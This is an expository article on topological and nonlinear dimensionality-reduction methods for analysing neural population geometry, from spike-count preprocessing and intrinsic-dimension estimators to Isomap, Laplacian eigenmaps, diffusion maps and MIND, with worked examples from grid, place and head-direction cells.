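# Topological and nonlinear dimensionality-reduction tools for neural population geometry

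## What population geometry is and what the tools look for

Population geometry is the study of the shapes that the joint activity of many neurons forms when each moment of a recording is treated as a point in space. It developed in neuroscience, where modern electrodes record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and researchers now also apply it to artificial neural networks. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, treat biological and artificial networks as a shared problem because in both, many units carry information jointly and single units are often hard to interpret.

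For decades physiologists studied one neuron at a time. Curto (2016), in *What can topology tell us about the neural code?*, describes the founding discoveries. Around 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired rapidly when a black bar appeared at one angle; other neurons fired for other angles. About a decade later O'Keefe found place cells in the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal passes through one region of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Physiologists usually summarize such cells with a tuning curve, a plot of a cell's average firing rate against the quantity it responds to. Two other cell types come up constantly in this field. Head-direction cells each fire when the animal's head points in one direction. Grid cells, which Edvard and May-Britt Moser discovered in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, each fire at many places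 that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

Tuning curves are less helpful in brain areas further from sensory input. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes neurons whose firing rates depend on several task variables at once and whose coding changes partway through a trial. A plot of one such neuron's firing rate against a single variable can be hard to interpret, even when the pattern across the population is simple.

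### From a table of activity to a cloud of points

The analysis starts with a table of spike counts. A researcher cuts the recording into short time bins, perhaps a tenth of a second each, and gives every bin a row and every neuron a column. Each entry is the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) that one neuron fired in one bin. With three neurons, a row might read 4, 0, 1. That row is the population vector for that moment, and its numbers are also the coordinates of a point, at 4 on the first axis, 0 on the second and 1 on the third. At that bin size, ten minutes of recording gives 6,000 points, which together make up the point cloud. With 150 neurons the procedure is the same, but the space has 150 axes and can't be drawn. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension. As Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) point out in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding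 dimensionality of neural activity*, it carries no information about the structure of the activity, since a bigger electrode array raises it without changing the brain.

If every neuron fired independently of the others, the cloud would be a shapeless haze. Real clouds usually have some shape, because the neurons respond to common causes. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, write this as

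y(t) = F(x(t)) + ξ(t)

Here y(t) is the population vector at time t, and x(t) is a short list of D numbers, such as the animal's heading or position. F turns those numbers into a firing rate for each neuron, and ξ(t) is the remainder, mostly noise. x(t) is called the latent variable because it isn't observed directly in the spikes. Without the noise, D numbers are enough to locate any point in the cloud, so the cloud lies on a D-dimensional surface however many neurons are recorded. That surface is the neural manifold, and D is its intrinsic dimension.

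Mathematicians use "manifold" more strictly, for a space that looks like ordinary flat space at close range. Chung and Abbott acknowledge that neural data often don't meet this definition, because noise blurs the surface and experiments sample it sparsely. In practice, the word means a smooth shape that the data points lie near.

### Why an angle gives a ring and a hexagonal pattern gives a torus

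Suppose an animal turns slowly through a full circle while electrodes record its head-direction cells. Each cell's firing rate rises and falls smoothly as the heading passes that cell's preferred direction, so the population vector also moves smoothly. When the animal faces its starting direction again, every cell is back at its original rate, so the population vector has traced a closed curve.

The loop could still cross itself. A single cell with a symmetrical tuning curve that peaks at north fires equally at 40 degrees east and 40 degrees west of north, so its firing rate does not distinguish those headings. If the population includes enough cells with other preferred directions that no two headings produce the same list of rates, the loop has no crossings and forms a ring. This argument does not depend on the exact form of the tuning curves or on where the cells sit in the tissue, and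 researchers can look for the ring without measuring the heading.

When an animal explores an open square box, the activity of its place cells forms a bent two-dimensional sheet with no holes. An obstacle in the middle of the box adds a hole to the sheet. Curto shows that an analyst could in principle find this hole without any map of the room. Cells that fire together have overlapping place fields, and a list of which groups overlap is enough to recover the holes in the space that the fields cover. The proof requires every field and every overlap to be a single piece without holes.

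Grid cells break that condition because each one has many separate firing fields, but we can get around this by looking at one tile of the pattern. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) explains that cells in the same grid module share the scale and orientation of their lattice and differ only in its position. When the rat moves from one of a cell's firing fields to the next, every other cell in the module also returns to its earlier rate. The population vector therefore repeats from tile to tile, and one tile contains every state the module can show.

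A convenient tile is a rhombus whose corners are four neighbouring firing spots of one cell. A rat leaving across the right side produces the same population vectors as one entering across the left, so the two sides are the same set of states. Gluing them together turns the rhombus into a tube. The top and bottom match in the same way, and joining the ends of the tube gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Yoon, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations*, compare a square version to the video game *Asteroids*, where whatever leaves one edge of the screen reappears at the opposite edge. The torus exists only in the space of neural activity, not in the ordinary box where the rat runs.

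A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops (one around the tube, one around the central hole) and one enclosed void. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports this combination in recordings from rats.

### Topology, geometry and dynamics

Topology covers the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing or fusing, such as its number of pieces, loops and voids. A rubber band has the same topology whether it is lying flat or crumpled in a pocket, but its geometry, meaning its distances, angles and curvature, changes. Yoon and colleagues present the loss of fine geometric detail as an acceptable tradeoff for a description that stays reliable in messy data. Researchers dispute whether place cells also leave out this detail. Curto describes an experiment in which Dabaghian and colleagues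 ran animals along a track with flexible joints and changed its angles. The place fields moved with the track and kept their order, which suggests that the cells encode which places are next to each other. Curto still thinks the cells also carry considerable geometric information.

Dynamics describes where the population vector goes next and how it responds to a perturbation. Shuffling the rows of the table preserves the cloud's topology and geometry but removes the dynamics.

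A ring can arise in two ways. Bayones and colleagues distinguish a manifold that a circuit imposes through its own connections from one that inherits its form from the variable the cells encode. The argument about the turning animal needed only the tuning curves, so it holds in either case. Calling the ring an attractor is a stronger claim. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. They say that in a real circuit, a researcher should see states stay within a low-dimensional subset, return to it after a disturbance, and persist there for a long time without outside input. A static point cloud provides evidence only about the first of these. Papers that infer a ring attractor from a ring need further evidence, for instance from sleep, when the senses supply little information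 about heading.

### Why counting straight axes can mislead

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard first step in examining a point cloud. It measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix. These eigenvectors define perpendicular axes. The first runs in the direction of greatest variance, and each subsequent axis captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The linear dimension is the number of axes needed to capture most of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic call this the embedding dimension and give 80% as a common threshold.

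A ring's intrinsic dimension is always one, since a single angle locates any point. Its linear dimension depends on how the ring bends. If each cell's rate follows a cosine of the heading θ, every rate is a constant plus a mixture of cos θ and sin θ, so the ring lies in a plane and PCA needs two axes. Narrower tuning curves are sums of many waves, including cos 2θ, cos 3θ and higher frequencies, and each added frequency extends the ring along two more axes.

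De and Chaudhuri show that for bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ, measured as a fraction of the full circle, the variance along successive axes shrinks as exp(−4π²σ²p²), where p is the number of waves around the circle. From their formula, about 0.44/σ axes hold 95% of the variance. That is two or three axes for a width of 72 degrees (σ = 0.2) and about six for a width of 27 degrees (σ = 0.075). In the second case, an analyst who equated axes with variables would report a six-dimensional code for a single angle. More data would not correct the error, because the calculation contains no noise. A plot of only the first two components can also mislead by making a bent ring appear to cross itself when the full-dimensional ring does not.

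How far the linear dimension overestimates the number of latent variables depends on the cells. De and Chaudhuri expect only a modest overestimate for head-direction cells, which have broad tuning. The overestimate is far larger for place cells, which can each cover under 1% of a large environment. It also grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. With eight variables and fairly broad tuning, the linear dimension exceeds 600,000. These results are for idealised tuning curves, but recordings also show curvature. In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) fitted curved surfaces to recordings from 774 channels in macaque visual cortex and found that some were saddle-shaped.

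The linear dimension is still useful. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes, while linear dimension reflects how the brain processes that information. A downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs reads the cloud along one straight direction, and extra directions make it easier to read one variable without interference from another. Bayones and colleagues accordingly use "subspace" for whatever a linear method returns and reserve "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a form that linear projections miss, and demonstrably constrains the activity.

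### The same table from an artificial network

An artificial network, whose units are numbers computed by a program, yields the same kind of table. Each row holds the activations for one input, such as an image or a word in a sentence, and each column holds the activations of one unit. Every definition above still applies, but working with artificial networks is very different in practice, and mostly easier.

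An electrode array records a small and partly accidental sample of a circuit. In an artificial network, the researcher can record every unit, for as many inputs as computing resources allow. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) says it is not unusual to use the responses of every neuron in a network to millions of natural stimuli. A network with fixed weights and no built-in randomness also gives the same activations each time it receives the same input. An animal that sees the same picture twice produces two different population vectors, so repeated presentations of a stimulus give a small cloud of points. However, many artificial networks handle each input separately, so the rows of their data have no natural order in time and there are no dynamics to study.

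Interventions are also easy to make, though interpreting their results takes more care. A researcher can delete a unit (ablation), overwrite its activation with one from another input (patching) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering), then restore the network and try again. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that after a researcher ablates attention heads (the components that move information between words), later parts of the network partly compensate. The measured effect therefore combines what the heads did with how the rest of the network reacted. Neuroscientists have seen the same problem in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one song area disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same area.

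### Four families of tools

Neighbour-graph methods, such as Isomap and UMAP, link each population vector to its nearest neighbours and use the links to draw a map, to show where each moment sits along the shape. Persistent homology is used to find what kind of shape it is. It counts holes at every distance scale and records in a barcode the range of scales over which each hole lasts. Latent-variable models, such as LFADS, infer a few hidden, time-varying quantities that could have produced the noisy spikes. Contrastive and label-guided embedding methods, such as CEBRA, train a network to place related moments close together, to find which coordinates of the activity vary with time or with a particular behaviour.

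Bayones and colleagues warn that the methods that produce maps can distort the geometry, so a ring in a map still needs an independent check.

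## Preparing a recording and estimating its dimension

To turn electrode voltages into a table of spike counts, a researcher has to decide which spikes came from which neuron, which neurons to keep, how wide to make the time bins, and how much to smooth. Each of these choices moves the points in the cloud, and a bad choice can erase a real ring or create a false one.

### Choosing the cells

Spike sorting assigns each spike to a neuron by the shape of its electrical trace on nearby contacts. Two groups of similar spikes may come from one neuron or from two neighbours. A neuron needs a moment to recover after each spike, so if spikes in one group rarely occur close in time to spikes in the other, the two groups may be a single cell. With grid cells, however, Gardner and colleagues found that such gaps often came from two cells that fire in different places, so they checked the software's merges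 by hand. A wrong merge creates a unit that fires at both places, which brings distant parts of the manifold closer together.

Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) used the same recordings in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* and scored each barcode from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to an ideal torus's. In one module, the score for the loops was 0.75 with only the 93 pure grid cells. It fell to 0.23 when they added the module's other 73 cells, which also respond to head direction and so bring in an extra variable. In another module, adding 18 such cells raised the score from 0.45 to 0.54, so a stricter selection of cells isn't always better.

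Selecting cells by their tuning can also make the analysis circular. The activity of cells chosen for their heading tuning will form a ring almost automatically, by the argument about the turning animal. It is more informative to choose the cells in one condition and look for the shape in another, as Gardner and colleagues did when they studied the same grid cells during waking and sleep.

### Bins, smoothing and scaling

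If a cell fires at 10 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond bin holds one spike on average. If the spikes arrive at random (a Poisson process, the usual first model of spiking), the standard deviation is also one, so the noise is as large as the signal. A one-second bin holds 10 spikes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the noise is only about a third of the signal. But an animal turning at 90 degrees per second covers a quarter of the ring in that second, and the average of those states lies inside the ring, where the hole should be.

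The usual compromise is to use short bins and then smooth the data by replacing each spike with a narrow bell curve in time. The width of that curve limits how many dimensions can be measured. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* estimates the limit by dividing the duration of the behaviour by the width of the filter. For a gait cycle of 942 milliseconds and a filter of 128 milliseconds, that gives at most about 7.4 dimensions. The measured values were between 2 and 4. Halving the filter width barely changed them, while doubling it compressed them, which is good evidence that the original width had not compressed them.

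There is no standard kernel width. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* uses 60 ms for topology and 100 ms for grouping cells in two rats, but 100 ms and 500 ms, respectively, for a rat from another experiment. Very wide kernels also risk making unrelated slow signals trace out loops, which a good null model has to detect.

The relative timing of spikes across cells also matters. When di Sarra and colleagues shifted each spike by its own random amount, the torus persisted under small shifts but disappeared once their standard deviation reached a critical value between 103 and 484 milliseconds, depending on the module. The individual cells' hexagonal firing maps hardly changed. Clear single-cell maps are therefore poor evidence that spike timing is precise enough for population analysis.

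The next step is to scale the spike counts. The variance of a count grows with its mean, so the fastest-firing cells would otherwise dominate the distances between points. Taking the square root of each count removes most of this effect. For Poisson spikes with mean μ, the variance of the square root is roughly (1/(2√μ))² × μ = 1/4, which doesn't depend on the rate unless the counts are very low. Z-scoring is a more drastic correction that subtracts each cell's mean and divides by its standard deviation, giving every cell the same weight. Bouss and colleagues z-score their channels to put them on a consistent scale. However, a nearly silent cell, whose few spikes may be mostly noise, then counts as much as a well-tuned one.

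### Quiet moments, distances and thinning

When a whole population goes quiet, the population vector drops towards the origin whatever the animal's heading. If this happens often, the ring becomes the rim of a cone with the silent state at its tip. A loop on a cone can shrink to the tip, so the ring's hole disappears. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, found this shape in an artificial recurrent network they trained to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The network begins each trial silent and moves out to a ring of states.

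Researchers often drop near-silent bins for this reason. In navigation experiments they also drop periods when the animal stands still, since the cells may not track its current position then. But selecting time points can change which activity the result describes. The standard grid-cell analysis keeps the time points with the highest average activity, and when di Sarra and colleagues used random time points instead, the torus score dropped drastically. They suggest that the busiest moments fall at the peaks of brain rhythms, when spiking is more regular. On this evidence, the clear torus describes those moments better than the whole session.

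Pooling different brain states can also inflate the covariance between neurons, because a change of state shifts the activity of many cells at once. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) recorded from the visual cortex of mice in front of a blank grey screen and identified between 5 and 11 activity states per session. They found that the average covariance was much higher across the whole session than within one state, and they argue for estimating dimension within states as well as across them.

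The researcher must also choose a distance. Euclidean distance depends on both the pattern of activity and its overall level, while cosine distance, 1 − a·b/(|a||b|), depends only on the pattern. For example, the population vectors (4, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 2) are about 4.1 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. Cosine distance helps when arousal scales every cell's rate together, because it collapses the cone back into a ring, but it is the wrong choice when the overall level carries information. It is also unreliable when the population is nearly silent. The vectors (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) differ by only two stray spikes, yet their cosine distance is 1, the largest possible for spike counts.

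The order of the steps matters because z-scoring moves the origin from silence to the average state, so cosine distance no longer ignores changes that scale all firing rates by the same factor. Gardner and colleagues also project their data onto a few principal components before measuring cosine distances, which become less reliable in high-dimensional spaces. Keeping too few components would make separate parts of the manifold overlap.

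Persistent homology takes a lot of computation when there are many points, so researchers thin the point cloud first. Random thinning is simple but keeps stray points, and a few of those can bridge a hole. Gardner and colleagues favour points in dense neighbourhoods. This removes stray points, but it could also remove a part of the manifold that the animal rarely visited and leave a gap in a real ring.

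### Counting axes

With the cloud prepared, the researcher can ask how many dimensions it has. The participation ratio counts straight axes without a cutoff such as 80% of the variance. If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, it is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

The participation ratio equals 1 when a single axis holds all the variance and N when all N axes hold equal shares. For eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22, so the participation ratio is 8²/22 = 64/22, or about 2.9. It is below 4 because the four axes hold unequal shares of the variance.

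This is still a linear dimension, so narrow tuning inflates it for a ring. The eigenvalues from De and Chaudhuri, exp(−4π²σ²p²) for tuning width σ, show by how much. Letting p run over all the whole numbers, positive and negative, and replacing the sums with integrals gives

Σλ ≈ 1/(2√π σ) and Σλ² ≈ 1/(2√(2π) σ)

up to constants that cancel, so PR ≈ 1/(√(2π) σ), or about 0.4/σ. A tuning width of 27 degrees gives a participation ratio of about 5, and a width of 7 degrees gives about 20. The reason is fairly intuitive. Two headings much further apart than the tuning width excite almost entirely different cells, so their population vectors are nearly perpendicular, and narrower tuning makes room for more of these perpendicular directions around the ring. *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* reports the same trend in a recurrent network: across seven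 groups of 11 units, effective dimension rose steadily as tuning narrowed.

The participation ratio also depends on how much of the system the researcher samples. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that with P stimuli and Q neurons, under some simplifying assumptions,

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the right-hand side is 0.035, so the measured value is about 29. The bias comes from terms in the calculation that pair a neuron or a stimulus with itself. The corrected estimator averages only over distinct neurons and distinct stimuli. Its estimates changed much less than the usual ones when four brain datasets were subsampled. It also worked on the language model Llama 3, where the usual estimate from a tenth of the sentences was far too low. The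 derivation assumes that stimuli are drawn independently, which suits separately presented images better than successive time bins.

Parallel analysis instead counts the axes that hold more variance than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles each neuron's activity in time separately, which preserves its distribution of rates but destroys the correlations between neurons. Repeating this perhaps 200 times gives a range of chance values for the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on. The estimate is the number of eigenvalues of the unshuffled data that exceed the 95th percentile of the chance values for their rank. This is again a linear dimension, so strong bending inflates it too.

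### Counting coordinates from nearest neighbours

Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension have to use small patches, where a curved manifold is nearly flat. TwoNN (two nearest neighbours) uses the smallest patches available. For each point, it measures the distances r₁ and r₂ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.

If the points are evenly spread within the patch, the chance that a point's second neighbour is at least x times as far away as its nearest is x^(−D), because the volume of a D-dimensional ball grows as the Dth power of its radius. The ratio of the two distances, μ, therefore exceeds 2 for half the points on a curve, a quarter of the points on a surface and one in 64 in six dimensions. The average of ln μ is 1/D, so one simple estimate of D is the number of points divided by the sum of their ln μ values.

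TwoNN needs no assumption about the manifold's global shape, and density only has to be even over a tiny region. Working at such short range also makes it sensitive to noise. Noise that is independent across neurons spreads points in every direction, and when it is larger than the gaps between neighbouring points along the manifold, TwoNN measures the dimension of the noise. In the recurrent network with the cone-shaped manifold, where two coordinates (time and angle) should suffice, Fadanni and colleagues got an estimate of 7.03 from TwoNN. After they thinned the points so that the gaps between neighbours exceeded the noise, they got 2.05.

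### Tests on recordings of known dimension

In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) tested the estimators on simulated data of known dimension. They drew d independent signals from firing rates in monkey motor cortex and mixed them into 96 channels, the number in a common electrode array. For nonlinear data, they passed each channel through a steep exponential. In most tests, d was 6.

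Every estimator tested was accurate on linear data without noise. On strongly nonlinear data, the linear methods had errors of more than 400% of the true value, 6, while two neighbour methods stayed close to it: TwoNN and a related maximum-likelihood method that uses more neighbours. Parallel analysis still worked on mildly nonlinear data. The neighbour methods needed more than 50 channels on the nonlinear data. The maximum-likelihood method also needed around 600 samples, or 30 seconds at 50 milliseconds per bin, and TwoNN needed more than twice as many. The neighbour methods began to underestimate as d rose, and no method was reliable on nonlinear data when d was above 20.

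Noise caused the largest errors. Noise with just 1% of the signal's power made both neighbour methods overestimate the dimension of nonlinear data by about 200%, so a true dimension of 6 would be estimated as roughly 18. Altan and colleagues reduced the error by splitting the channels in half and training a network to find signals that both halves share, since independent noise won't appear in both. With 20% noise, the estimates were still about double the true value.

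A smaller test gave an even more discouraging result. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) calibrated TwoNN on 500 noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, a setting matched to its network activations. For a ring, whose true dimension is 1, TwoNN returned 18.7. The paper therefore draws no conclusions from its dimension estimates for the networks. This kind of calibration takes little computation, and it seems hard to justify reporting a TwoNN value without it.

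In real recordings, the difference in estimated dimension between two brain areas is often more reliable than either estimate alone. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* reports about three dimensions in the hippocampal area CA1 and five in the neighbouring subiculum, for rats in a T-shaped maze. It uses correlation dimension, which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The comparison is fair only if noise and sample size are similar in both areas. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* points out that the timescale of the activity and the number of recorded neurons strongly affect any such measure.

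### Newer estimators and a disputed case

Two recent methods are designed to estimate dimension locally without depending on each point's two nearest neighbours. In one, Chun and colleagues apply their corrected participation ratio to small neighbourhoods and use two repeats of each stimulus to cancel the noise. In simulations, this recovered the true local dimension where TwoNN's estimate was far too high. Because the method requires repeats, it can't be used on many recordings of free behaviour.

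Fadanni and colleagues instead fit the distribution of all pairwise distances within a neighbourhood to the curve expected for a D-dimensional cloud. They do this for neighbourhoods of many sizes, discard those that look curved or fit badly, and take the most common estimate. On a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, the global version of the method gave 2.73 and the local version 2.04. On the nonlinear benchmark of Altan and colleagues, the method gave 5.8 for a true dimension of 6 and 20.7 for 20, but only 17.2 for 40. They also found that this benchmark has a dense core with long, sparse arms and no detectable curvature. Success on it is therefore better evidence that a method can cope with uneven sampling than that it can handle a bent ring.

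Fadanni and colleagues then analyzed a well-known recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. An earlier analysis had found that responses to 2,800 natural images fill a very large number of linear dimensions. Narrow tuning to only a few variables can produce the same result, so it was unclear whether the responses were truly high-dimensional. They estimated intrinsic dimensions of 215 and 189 in two recordings, while TwoNN, which is known to underestimate in this range, gave about 55 and 30. Fadanni and colleagues detected no curvature and concluded that the high dimension is real. That is probably the better interpretation, although 2,800 points are very sparse in a space of 200 dimensions, and the test could have missed curvature at a finer scale.

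## Recovering coordinates from a graph of neighbouring states

An estimate of intrinsic dimension gives the number of coordinates a manifold needs, but not where the neural state at each moment lies on it. Neighbour-graph methods find those positions. They rely only on short distances, which they chain together to build long ones.

These methods all start from the neighbour graph, in which each population vector is a node linked to its k nearest neighbours. The relation can be one-sided, because an isolated point's nearest neighbour may have k other points closer to it. A common rule is to link two points if either is among the other's k nearest.

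### Shortest paths through the graph

Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000, gives each link a length equal to the distance between the two population vectors it joins. It then finds the shortest route through the graph between every pair of points. On a ring of radius 1, opposite headings are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the graph.

The last step, classical multidimensional scaling, turns the table of route lengths into coordinates. It squares every length, subtracts the mean of each row and each column, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −1/2. If the lengths were straight-line distances, the resulting table would contain the dot products between the centred points. The coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of this new table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025),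 in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that the same step applied to straight-line distances gives PCA, so Isomap differs from PCA only in using route lengths instead.

Shortest-path distances through the graph sometimes add little. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* applied classical scaling directly to the cosine distances between hippocampal population vectors, and Isomap produced a similar embedding.

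### A ring of twelve points and a chain of twelve

Laplacian eigenmaps uses the same graph but skips the routes. In its simplest version, W_ij is 1 if points i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. The method looks for a number f_i for each point such that linked points get similar numbers, which means making the sum of W_ij(f_i − f_j)² small while holding the overall spread of the numbers fixed. The solutions satisfy

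Lf = λDf, with L = D − W

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds each point's number of links. The eigenvalues λ are those of the normalised Laplacian, and a small λ means that f changes slowly along the graph. The first solution gives every point the same number, with λ = 0, and the analyst discards it. The next few solutions are the coordinates.

A small case shows why this recovers a ring. Take 12 points, numbered 0 to 11, each with links to the point before it and the point after it, and with point 11 joined to point 0. Every point has two links, so the equation requires the average of f over a point's two neighbours to equal (1 − λ) times f at the point itself. Try f_j = cos(2πkj/12). The average over the two neighbours is

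½[cos(2πk(j+1)/12) + cos(2πk(j−1)/12)] = cos(2πk/12) × cos(2πkj/12)

so this f is a solution with λ = 1 − cos(2πk/12). The matching sine works equally well. For k = 1, both have λ = 0.134. Plotting the cosine against the sine puts point j at an angle of 30j degrees on a circle, so the 12 points appear evenly spaced and in the right order. An analyst can read off the angle, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction. The next pair, at k = 2, has λ = 0.5 and winds around twice, which puts opposite points on top of each other.

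Cutting the link between points 11 and 0 turns the graph into an open chain, like the states of an animal walking once along a corridor. One coordinate describes this chain completely. The solutions become f_j = cos(πkj/11), with λ = 1 − cos(πk/11). If x is the first coordinate and y the second, then y = 2x² − 1, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The straight chain therefore appears as a parabola that opens upward.

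In this arc, y is a function of x and contains no new information, though it's easy to misread the arc as a second variable or as a ring with a gap that more data would fill. The eigenvalues help distinguish a chain from a ring. An evenly sampled ring has two equal leading eigenvalues, 0.134 and 0.134 here, while the chain has 0.041 and 0.159, a ratio of almost four. Uneven sampling also makes the ring's two eigenvalues unequal, so an intermediate ratio could come from either shape.

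### Diffusion distance

Diffusion maps replace the shortest route with an average over many routes. Imagine a walker that moves along randomly chosen links. Let p_t(i, m) be the probability that a walker starting at point i is at point m after t steps, and let π(m) be the share of time it spends at m in the long run, which is proportional to m's number of links. The diffusion distance between i and j is

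D_t(i, j)² = Σ_m [p_t(i, m) − p_t(j, m)]² / π(m)

Two points are close if walkers that start from them soon have similar chances of being anywhere. The same quantity can be written with eigenvectors:

D_t(i, j)² = Σ_k μ_k^(2t) [ψ_k(i) − ψ_k(j)]²

Here the ψ_k are the solutions from Laplacian eigenmaps, suitably scaled, and the μ_k are the eigenvalues of the matrix of one-step probabilities. Multiplying each ψ_k by μ_k^t therefore gives coordinates in which the ordinary distance between two states equals their diffusion distance.

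Taking more steps removes more of the fine detail. Suppose the walker on the 12-point ring stays put half the time (otherwise it would alternate between odd and even points). Then μ_k = 1 − λ_k/2, which is 0.933 for the pair of eigenvectors that traces the circle once and 0.75 for the pair that goes around twice. After ten steps, the first pair is at 50% of its original size and the second at only 6%, so the distances depend mainly on position around the ring as given by the first pair.

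Diffusion maps can also correct for how long the animal spent in each state. A rat that pauses at a reward port contributes thousands of nearly identical population vectors, and the random walk stays among them for longer. Dividing each link's weight by the local density of points at both ends largely removes this effect. De Bodt and colleagues recommend the correction when uneven sampling comes from how researchers collected the data. In a behaving animal, the uneven sampling may be of interest, so whether to correct for it depends on the research question.

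### False links and the choice of k

A single wrong link can ruin an Isomap embedding. If noise places two opposite points of the 12-point ring close enough to be linked, their distance falls from six steps to one. The link also shortens routes between other points near its two ends, changing 19 of the 66 pairwise distances in total. The scaling step then folds the ring towards a figure of eight.

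De Bodt and colleagues report that diffusion distances are less sensitive than shortest-path distances to shortcuts created by false links. In a graph with 50 true links per point, a random walker at one end of a false link follows it about once in 51 steps, whereas a shortest path includes the link whenever it shortens the route. For the same reason, some researchers use spectral distances such as these as input to persistent homology when the data are noisy.

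The choice of k determines how many false links the graph contains. A large k links points across the hole, and in the extreme it links every point to every other, leaving the graph with no shape. A small k breaks the graph into pieces. Isomap then finds no path between the pieces, and Laplacian eigenmaps uses its first coordinates to separate them. De Bodt and colleagues show this in gene-activity data from 23,800 mouse brain cells, where Laplacian eigenmaps collapsed whole classes of cells almost into single points.

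In time-series data, a population vector's nearest neighbours may simply be the vectors recorded just before and after it. With 10-millisecond bins and a 100-millisecond smoothing kernel, for example, the 20 nearest neighbours may all come from the same 200 milliseconds. The graph then follows the order of the recording, and separate visits to the same state stay unconnected. An analyst can exclude neighbours that are close in time, or raise the number of neighbours, k, until the links join different visits. No formula gives the right k, so it is sensible to repeat the analysis over a range of values and check whether the shape stays the same.

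### Finding variables without measuring behaviour

In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) tested how much Laplacian eigenmaps could recover from neural activity alone. Four mice ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track for water at both ends while a head-mounted microscope imaged 452 to 547 cells per mouse in hippocampal area CA1. The researchers marked every cell as active or inactive in each video frame. They linked each frame to the nearest 0.25–0.5% of frames and reduced the data to ten coordinates, then ran the method again on those ten with much larger neighbourhoods to get three.

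The frames formed a few dense clusters that the network visited in a repeating cycle. One cluster came up twice per cycle and had two distinct subtypes. The researchers consulted the video of the mice only after finding this structure. The clusters matched drinking at the left end, drinking at the right end, turning at each end, and running, with one subtype for each running direction. PCA did not show these discrete states. Within each running direction, the frames lay along a line, and the researchers could reconstruct the mouse's position from the order of states on that line once they had chosen which end was which.

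The result was more surprising in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area with no well-established variable like place. In three mice on the same task, with 521 to 603 cells each, the network went through its cycle twice per full lap, because both ends of the track produced the same states. During runs, activity followed the distance from the start of the run, regardless of direction. Rubin and colleagues call this variable the trajectory phase, and a search only for place cells would probably have missed it. Trajectory phase explained 67% of the variance in activity, against 48% for elapsed time and 40% for speed and acceleration combined.

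They also analysed existing recordings of head-direction cells and found a ring during both waking and REM sleep. They could use each cell's tuning to positions on the sleep ring to decode the animal's heading when awake, up to a rotation and reflection.

Decoding is the best evidence in the study because the researchers built the maps without using behavioural data. The dimension and hole counts are weaker evidence because they were calculated on the reduced coordinates, and the embedding might already have changed the shape. The ring also describes only moments when many cells were active. The two head-direction recordings had 62 and 41 cells, and the researchers discarded any 100-millisecond bin with fewer than 15 of them active.

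### Distances from transitions

MIND (manifold inference from neural dynamics) uses the order of the time bins, which Isomap and Laplacian eigenmaps ignore. Low, Lewallen and colleagues introduced it in their 2018 paper *Probing variability in a cognitive map using manifold inference from neural dynamics* to explain why hippocampal cells fire differently on repeated runs through the same place.

MIND estimates the probability P that the population moves from one state to another in the next time step, and treats likely transitions as short distances. In a random walk, the chance of covering a distance d in a short time falls off roughly as exp(−d²/c) for some constant c, so MIND uses √(−log P), which is roughly proportional to d, as the distance. It then chains these local distances into shortest paths and finds coordinates that reproduce them, much as Isomap does. Two states that look similar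 but never follow each other can therefore end up far apart.

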